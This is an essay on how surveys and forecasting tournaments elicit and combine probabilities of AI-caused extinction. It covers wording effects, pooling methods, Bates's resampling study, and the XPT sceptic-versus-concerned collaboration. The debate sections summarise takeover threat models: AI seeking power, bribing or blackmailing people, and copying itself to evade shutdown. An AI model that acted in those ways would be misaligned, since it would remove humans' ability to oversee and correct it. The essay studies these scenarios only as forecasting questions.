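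The critic agreed with both points but thought they settled little, because the effect of the format could be much smaller than the public's nearly millionfold drop and still be enormous. Suppose that changing the format cut the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The estimated probability of extinction from AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for the superforecasters, and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for the experts. Even with these smaller drops, the risk would look negligible and the gap between the two groups would almost disappear.

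Those factors are invented, and there is good reason to doubt that the superforecasters' real factor is so large. They had already put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percent format evidently didn't stop them from going far below 1%. This doesn't show that they can tell one in a million from one in 100,000.

The wording of a question also affects AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey in the AI Impacts series, asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening (10%, 50% or 90%). It asked others for the chance that the event would happen within a given number of years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question, and the organisers averaged them. In the 2023 survey, changing the wording changed the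 median by a factor of two. None of these surveys compared percentages with odds, so we can't tell from them whether switching between the two would change experts' answers twofold or a thousandfold. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried its second questionnaire on experts or superforecasters.

Before they answered, the XPT's participants also saw seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The median of the AI experts' first private estimates was 6%. The list could have anchored them, or they could have known these estimates for years and largely agreed with them. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest figures on the list as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go above them.

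The superforecasters had the same material and began at 0.5%, a tenth of the most common figure. Some of them openly rejected the anchor. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. So seeing a list of numbers doesn't move everyone's forecast towards them. The list may still have influenced the experts, but only a tournament in which some participants didn't see it could show by how much.

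### A correct answer with the wrong label

Wording can also mislead the people who report the results. For example, LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress was a predicted share of panelists' votes, but the institute first published it as a probability.

The first description also left out that panelists would choose only the closest match. An expert might be sure that AI won't write prize-worthy novels or cure cancer by 2030 and still expect some colleagues to choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three. Readers pointed out these mistakes in November 2025, and the institute quickly rewrote the sentence. The panelists' answers were fine, so no one had to answer the question again.

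### Better ways to ask

The remedy the institute has discussed most is to offer comparison events and ask whether the risk is higher or lower. Karger tried it on Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, who guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger then mentioned that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000 people. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

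Here the comparison raised the estimate and made it much more accurate, so examples don't always lower people's answers. Rodriguez could improve her estimate because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, but it is less clear what anyone knows about how lightning compares with extinction from AI. Karger expects examples spread across the whole range of probabilities to help, but says nobody has shown this yet.

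Stan Pinsent, in a comment on the post by Morris, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first. A forecaster would decide whether the risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and only then choose a number. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal from 2005, would make this the unit of measurement:

Improbability = −log₁₀(p)

Each step up the scale means an event is ten times less likely. A royal flush in five cards scores 5.8 and a Powerball jackpot 8.1. The graduates' two medians for AI extinction would be 1.7 and 7.5, with the XPT's experts at 1.5 and its superforecasters at 2.4. This scale puts 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a full step apart, whereas a percent scale crowds both below 1%. But it might well have its own anchor, since people given a scale from 0 to 10 may drift towards 5, which is 1 in 100,000.

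In their 2022 paper on judgments of existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend avoiding very small numbers where possible. In one of their methods, forecasters start with a probability and choose an outcome to fit it, such as the death toll they think has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. Another method breaks a rare event into conditional steps. Steps of 10%, 5% and 2% multiply to 1 in 10,000, but the forecaster never has to judge a probability smaller than 1 in 50. This second method has the same difficulties as other multi-step models. Karger and colleagues also favour the logarithmic scoring rule over the Brier score.

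Consistency checks take less effort. Somebody who gives a 1% risk of extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk. Pinsent would point this out and let them revise. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, sees a similar problem in the XPT's definition of extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which means the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive, and suggests asking about intermediate death tolls too. If Grilo's suspicion is right, the published extinction figures are too high even as a record of what the forecasters believed.

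A consistent forecaster can still be wrong, so the institute also wants to test accuracy. One plan is to have forecasters predict events in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probability of every event because they set it. Another is to ask about rare events with good records. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Karger said that after a few hundred participants, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but he wasn't sure the pattern would hold. The institute doesn't seem to have published a final result.

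Even a clear result would leave a gap between lightning deaths, which have a base rate, and AI extinction, which has none. Karger hopes to narrow this gap with intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records help answer that question, but forecasters also have to guess how technology will change.

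## How does the method of combining answers change the result?

Panel members rarely agree, so anyone who wants a single figure has to combine their answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the first extinction question was more than three times the median. When some answers are far below 1%, the choice of method can change the result several hundredfold.

### Five forecasts

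Suppose five people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 4.7%. The 20% estimate accounts for 4 of those 4.7 percentage points. The median is the middle estimate, 0.4%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Convert the n forecasts into odds (o₁, o₂ and so on), multiply these together, and take the nth root:

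O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five odds multiply to about 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the fifth root of that, O, is about 0.002. The combined probability is O/(1 + O), or about 0.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, which is why forecasters also call the method log-odds pooling.

Trimming means dropping equal numbers of the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest. Without the highest and lowest forecasts, the mean falls to 1.2% and the geometric mean of odds rises to 0.5%. Extremising means pushing a combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and the 0.2% in this example becomes about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000.

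| Method | Original forecasts | Lowest cut to one in a billion | Lowest cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.009% | 0.001% | 0% |

Cutting the lowest forecast from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the mean by only 0.00002 percentage points, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds about fourfold (the fifth root of 1,000). Doubling the highest forecast to 40% would raise the mean to 8.7% but the geometric mean of odds only to 0.24%. The mean therefore depends mostly on the most worried person. The geometric mean can depend heavily on whether the least worried person wrote one in a million or one in a billion, and few people can say what would make them choose one over the other.

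A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other four people believe. A single answer of 100% makes the result 100%, and if a panel has one of each, the geometric mean is undefined. Organisers who pool odds therefore have to replace zeros with another number, and the result can depend heavily on which number they choose. Replacing the zero with one in a million gives 0.2%, while replacing it with 1% gives 1.2%. Using 1% also gives the person who thought a catastrophe was impossible a higher forecast than two of the others.

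The choice of method matters much less when the forecasts aren't close to 0% or 100%. If the five forecasts were 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, the mean would be 44%, the geometric mean of odds 43% and the median 40%.

### Evidence from ordinary questions

Francis Galton showed in 1907 that the average of a crowd's guesses could be more accurate than the individual guesses. Researchers have since proposed many refinements, but *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) found no agreed theory of how to combine experts' opinions, so researchers mostly compare methods by their accuracy.

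A card game shows why no average can always be right. A dealer gives Dana, Eli and Farah one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Dana and Eli each look at their own card and give Farah a 50% chance of winning. Every kind of average of their two estimates is also 50%, but Farah is certain to win. She must have the king, because Dana or Eli would have answered 0% if they held it.

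Something similar happens when experts hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it, and end at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1, so the combined evidence favours it by 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. The mean and the geometric mean of odds both give 25%, which is too close to 50%, but extremising with an exponent of 2 gives exactly 10%. McAndrew and colleagues also report a related mathematical result: averaging well-calibrated forecasts tends to produce a combined forecast that is too spread out.

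*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) compared several methods on real forecasts. Between 2011 and 2013, more than 2,300 people forecast 166 international events, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expansion of the European bailout fund by a certain date. A running average of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.111, where lower is better. A running pool of log odds scored 0.102. The researchers' own model, which pooled log odds over time and then recalibrated the result, scored 0.096. The running average also had the worst score within each group of short, medium and long questions.

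These scores don't show that it is always right to average odds. Satopää and colleagues also averaged the probabilities and then recalibrated the result, which scored 0.104, almost as well as the pool of log odds, which included its own correction. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting the crowd's excessive caution, which an organiser can do after averaging either probabilities or odds.

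Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were similar. On about 850 resolved questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice of average. Without that weighting, the three scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Extremising with an exponent of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, but an exponent of 1.5 helped on recent questions. The site's users were underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an exponent that suited the old questions could easily be too large for new ones.

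Log-odds pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, also has a theoretical attraction. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10% and another 0.1%, and both agree that some news multiplies the odds by ten. Log-odds pooling gives the same result whether they combine their forecasts before or after updating on the news. Averaging the probabilities and then updating gives 35%, while updating first and then averaging gives 27%. Defenders of averaging reply that the news should also change each forecaster's weight, because it surprised the first less than the second. With the weights adjusted this way, averaging gives 35% in either order.

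The main argument for the median is that extreme answers have little effect on it. In the five-person example, the two highest forecasters could both answer 99%, or the two lowest could both answer zero, and the median would still be 0.4%. This helps when some participants misread the question or add a zero by accident, but it is a drawback if one of the extreme forecasters knows something that the others don't. The median of a small panel can also jump when one person leaves, if the answers near the middle are far apart. If the person who answered 0.4% dropped out, the median of the other four would be 1.55%.

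### Does this evidence apply below 1%?

Participants in the study by Satopää and colleagues gave their forecasts to the nearest percentage point, so they could not give a probability between 0% and 1%. All 166 questions received answers of both 0% and 100%. To avoid infinite log odds, the researchers changed these to 1% and 99%, and they report that the exact replacement values made little difference. That was reasonable for questions about elections and share prices, but it means the study doesn't test how to combine estimates such as one in a thousand and one in a million. The Metaculus comparison also used only forecasts between 1% and 99%.

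The Brier score adds to the problem, because a method could be wrong by a factor of ten at these small probabilities and its score would barely worsen.

Extremising also assumes a starting point of 50%. Satopää and colleagues made that the natural starting point by reversing some of their questions so that exactly half of the 166 events "happened". An AI catastrophe has no such natural midpoint. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in defence of the mean, gives an example in which two experts start at 10% and independent evidence raises each to 25%. Combining their evidence gives 50%, but extremising 25% in the usual way would lower it.

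One proposed remedy is to extremise away from a baseline instead of from 50%. If B is the odds of the baseline and a is the exponent, the formula becomes:

Extremised odds = B × (O/B)ᵃ

When the baseline is 50%, B is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one, which gives 0.009% in the five-person example. If the baseline is instead the 0.03% per century that Laplace's rule gave for human extinction, the same forecasts and exponent give about 0.5%, more than 50 times as much. An organiser can set the baseline for political questions by looking up how often past ones resolved "yes", but choosing a baseline for AI catastrophe requires much the same judgement that the panel was supposed to supply.

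Extremising also works best when forecasters have different information. Most participants in debates about AI risk have read the same arguments. If two of them reach 0.4% from the same argument, together they have little more evidence than either has alone, so extremising their forecasts would count that argument twice.

### When the mean is right

Suppose that exactly one of the five forecasters has the right model of AI risk, nobody can tell which, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The mean of their estimates then gives the correct expected number of deaths, 47 million. The geometric mean of odds gives about 2 million, which is too low because the one in five chance that the most worried forecaster is right contributes 40 million by itself.

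The central argument of *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that when each forecast is a rival model and one of them may be true, the overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities. It doesn't matter much whether the least worried forecaster answers one in a million or one in a billion, because either way almost all of the expected harm comes from the possibility that this forecaster is wrong.

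The mean also keeps probabilities consistent when somebody divides a risk into parts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 9% chance of a catastrophe from people misusing AI and 1% from AI escaping control, and another gives the reverse. If the two kinds can't both happen, each forecaster's total is 10%. The means are 5% and 5%, which also add up to 10%. The geometric means of the odds are each equivalent to a probability of about 3.1%, which add up to only about 6% instead of the 10% that both forecasters gave. An organiser could scale the two figures up until they add up to 10%, but then the published figure for misuse would depend on whether the organiser had also asked about loss of control.

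With the mean, one badly mistaken person can determine the result. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem worth buying. Another commenter replies with a case where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine see a long string of letters and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and answers 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the estimates gives the same result for both.

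For AI, how much weight a 20% forecast deserves depends on whether the person who made it is more like the lottery player or the one who checked the database. A reader who is sure that the forecaster is like the lottery player should exclude the forecast or give it less weight. Otherwise the forecast should count, because even a 5% chance that the true figure is 20% adds one percentage point to the risk.

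Even the mean can be misleading if it is taken at the wrong stage. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance of an institution failing at 10% and 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. The institution should last about 10 years on the first estimate and 1,000 on the second, so its expected lifespan is 505 years. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05%, which implies a lifespan of only about 20 years. The safest procedure is to calculate the quantity of interest under each forecast and then average the results. For the chance of a catastrophe by a fixed date, or the expected deaths from one, this means taking the ordinary mean of the forecasts.

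### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 15% if somebody builds AGI, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its views. Lowering its estimate below 3% would have counted as a major change. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), estimated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, using answers from people who were mostly much more worried than that figure suggests. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists the essay among the winners of a $25,000 third prize in a later contest with 135 submissions.

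Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's six premises, but had respondents assume that somebody would build AGI, removed the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe. The table gives the answers, combined using the geometric mean of odds.

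| Step, given the ones above | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
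| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall estimate, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because of how Bates combined the answers. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, so it might use the third person's answer for the first step and the thirtieth person's for the second. It then multiplied the six answers together to get one possible value for the risk, and repeated the process 5,000 times.

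Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when plausible calculations predict many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising because there was a 50% chance that none existed. Bates argued that an average risk of AI catastrophe can hide the same kind of split.

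Multiplication makes very low results common. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. A high answer can't compensate for a very low one, because no probability exceeds 100%. With six draws in each run, there is a good chance that at least one will be low.

The 5,000 products had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and an ordinary mean of 9.7%. Slightly more than half were below 3%, which is the basis for the claim that we more likely than not "live in a world" where the risk is under 3%. But about 5% were 50% or higher.

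Bates considered the spread more important than the 1.6%. To see why, suppose an incompetent electrician wired a fifth of the houses in a town, and those houses have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, compared with 1% for the rest. The average risk is about 11%, but no house has that risk, and a buyer would benefit from finding out who did the wiring. Likewise, Bates recommended that funders spend more on learning whether AI risk is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. Bates also didn't regard 1.6% as negligible, remarking that a 1.6% chance of dying would make it hard to decide whether to donate bone marrow to a stranger.

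Critics objected first to the choice of average. In 7.6% of the runs, the risk was above 35%. If those runs represent worlds we might live in, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of 9.7% is the right figure for deciding whether to bet on a catastrophe or how much to pay to prevent one. It is below the Future Fund's 15% but well above its 3% threshold. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean and replied that no single number can replace the whole distribution. That is a fair reason to publish the distribution, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe.

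The second objection is that drawing each answer from a different person assumes the answers are independent, so that someone's view on one step reveals nothing about their view on the next. Suppose one respondent gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99% to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because only one run in 64 uses the second person's answers for all six steps. Nearly all the other runs combine answers from both people into a view that neither holds.

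The same thing happened in Bates's data, though to a smaller degree. After a commenter asked, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together instead of shuffling them:

| | Answers shuffled | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |

Some respondents had skipped questions, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, shuffling seems to have lowered the mean risk estimate by almost half. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlated steps, but thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the main conclusion.

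Models that count safeguards can also underestimate risk when failures are correlated, as with the reactor pumps that shared a power supply. *What are the odds?* (2025) notes that a model's four layers of protection against AI catastrophe may really be only two if one layer disappears whenever another does.

The result also depended on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as another commenter had suggested, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The claim about living in a low-risk world also did not hold for every group. When Bates used only the experts' answers, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and ten reviewers, just 35–40% of the runs came out below 3%.

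A third objection is that the survey measured disagreement between people, which isn't the same as uncertainty about the world. One respondent might believe that survival depends, in effect, on a coin toss in 2040, while another might think that controlling AI is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Both would put the risk at 50%. Only the second believes that we live in either a safe world or a dangerous one and don't know which, but Bates asked for single numbers, so their answers would look identical. If all 42 people had given the same six numbers, all 5,000 runs would have produced the same risk, however unsure each person was.

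## Why do informed people differ by factors of ten to a million?

Every method of averaging hides how far apart the individual answers are. After months of argument, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 among the XPT's 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some of the tournament's participants answered exactly zero.

### How the answers are spread

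Two outliers are enough to produce a range that wide, so it matters how the other estimates were spread. Half of the superforecasters gave estimates between 0% and the group's median of 0.38%. Those estimates look close together on an ordinary percentage scale, but some differ by many factors of ten.

The 29 AI experts gave higher and less scattered answers. Apart from two very low ones, their answers were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their median was about 3%, which is also the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the answers did not cluster around it.

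Forecasts for 2030 varied more than those for 2100. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Even the 15 specialists in existential risk generally, whose answers for 2100 were within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other, disagreed deeply about 2030. Different views about when dangerous AI will arrive probably explain much of this. Someone who thinks it is decades away will give almost no chance of extinction by 2030, while someone who thinks it could arrive soon may give several percent. That difference matters less for forecasts to 2100.

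### Eight weeks of argument

The XPT's participants may have disagreed just because they hadn't understood each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning and thought that participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over 59 questions. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of mostly anonymous usernames.

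The institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with most of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and 11 concerned participants, who were expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Because the organisers chose people who were far apart, the size of the gap can't show how divided experts are in general.

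The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not have counted.

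| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had been released shortly before the project and had caught the attention of governments and the public. Only one of the six mentioned learning more about a point in the debate, which was how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another sceptic's forecast rose only because the original contained a typo.

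Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and people can summarise an argument without fully grasping its force.

It is also fairly normal for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said it had changed somebody's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the 22 forecasters mostly exchanged arguments about existing evidence.

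### What each side thinks

Both groups expected very capable AI but disagreed about what would happen after it arrived. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out before 2100. AI might do most mental work and still need people for many uncommon but important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. It would also need robots or some other way to control the physical world, and companies take years to adopt new technology. Meanwhile, people would notice the danger and respond. Even a hostile AI would struggle to kill everyone, and the sceptics saw no strong reason to expect an AI to try. One of them compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill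 in their kitchens but don't try to wipe out worldwide.

The concerned group replied that an AI could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. As in Carlsmith's model, almost any objective would give it a reason to seek power. It might then kill everyone as a precaution, or as a side effect of using up the Earth's resources. It wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. The group added that nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliably safe goals, and that commercial competition discourages caution.

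The forecasts for particular kinds of extinction by 2100 match these arguments. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the concerned group's median was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. For AI causing extinction intentionally, it was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. So the two groups disagreed most about what AI systems would do on their own.

The estimates were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

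| Median chance of at least one such outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three medians add up to more than 30% because medians of separate estimates need not add up to the median of the total.) The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Many of the sceptics were therefore not dismissing the danger. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

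### What would change their minds

Two people's estimates can differ widely just because they disagree about something that will soon become clear. Suppose Alice and Bob both think an AI catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. If Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, their overall estimates will be about 1% and 40%. In 2030, they will know whether the transformation happened, and nearly all of their disagreement will disappear.

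The organisers looked for real questions like this, which they called cruxes. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen by 2030 and the existential risk if it did. The table shows some of the median answers. The groups' original medians for existential risk were 25% and 0.1%.

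| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
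| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who already shared its outlook would change their minds. This could be tribal loyalty, but the organisers think it more likely that participants would see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if the safety researchers became less worried.

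The best question for bringing the groups together was the one about AI copying itself and evading shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues show its effect on two participants they call Blake and Yael, whose estimates were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they did not, it would fall to 19.2. Pooling the pair's odds gives a 22.2% chance that the testers would find them, so the expected gap is:

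0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Answering one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months would thus close about one percentage point of the gap, or 5% of it. The gap would narrow mainly if years passed without the discovery the question asks about, because the concerned group would then become slightly less worried.

One reason sceptics expect their estimates to change so little is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to later saying 1% or more, because a 10% chance of saying 1% contributes 0.1% to the average by itself.

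These conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. Participants estimated the risk if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on a version of the same question, which is below their original 25%. Some presumably expected the deaths to provoke a strong response from governments, while others saw them as proof that AI was out of control. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

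### All or any

Much of the spread comes from how people combine their judgements. Suppose there are four independent dangers, and a forecaster gives each a 5% chance of occurring. If humanity dies out only when all four occur, the risk is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. If any one of them is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Two people who agree on the probability of each danger could therefore differ by a factor of about 30,000 in their overall estimates.

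One concerned participant described the two camps in much the same way, saying that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while the concerned, like Soares, multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. This would also explain why the sceptics differed so much among themselves. Someone who gives each of four dangers a 50% chance instead of 5% gets a risk 10,000 times as high if extinction requires all four, but only about five times as high if one is enough. By the end of the project, the sceptics' highest forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, compared with 23 times for the concerned group.

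Estimates of small probabilities also have no obvious lower limit. titotal contrasts this with guessing the population of Tanzania. Most people know that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong they can be. They have no similar knowledge to stop them from answering one in a billion when asked about the probability of extinction.

Even plentiful data may not produce a reliable estimate. A study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. When titotal extends this trend to the whole human population, the result is a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. But a slight downward bend in the trend could cut that estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, and AI has caused far fewer deaths from which to estimate a trend.

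A wish to sound modest can push estimates too high. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because being 99% confident that it won't happen seems arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

### General outlook

People in the XPT who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratios are similar. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% versus 0.074%). So part of the disagreement about AI may be about how fragile humanity is.

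However, the sceptics in the 2023 project were mostly sceptical about extinction. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's estimate.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Forecasters take the outside view when they start from how often similar things have happened, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case. The sceptics leaned towards the outside view, on the grounds that societies usually change slowly and long theoretical arguments about the future are often wrong. The concerned group relied more on theory and thought that past rates were little use for something as new as advanced AI. But they also made a historical comparison, to the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary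 evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

### Who takes part

Experts who join a tournament about existential risk may not be typical. About 42% of the XPT's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. Some may have become worried through the movement, while others may have joined it because they were already worried. Either way, experts with fewer ties to the movement might well have given lower figures.

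In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed could therefore have been much more worried about AI, as a group, than those who signed up. As a made-up example, suppose half of the experts who signed up were worried, and 35% of them quit, compared with 67% of the others. The overall dropout rate would be 51%, and two thirds of those who stayed would be worried. But boredom or lack of time could have driven out both kinds of expert equally. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which would make them more receptive to arguments about extinction.

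The two groups in the follow-up project may have differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so the Forecasting Research Institute wonders whether they were more conscientious. Early reviewers of the report suspected that the concerned group was more open to experience. The participants didn't take a personality test, and neither trait would show which side was right.

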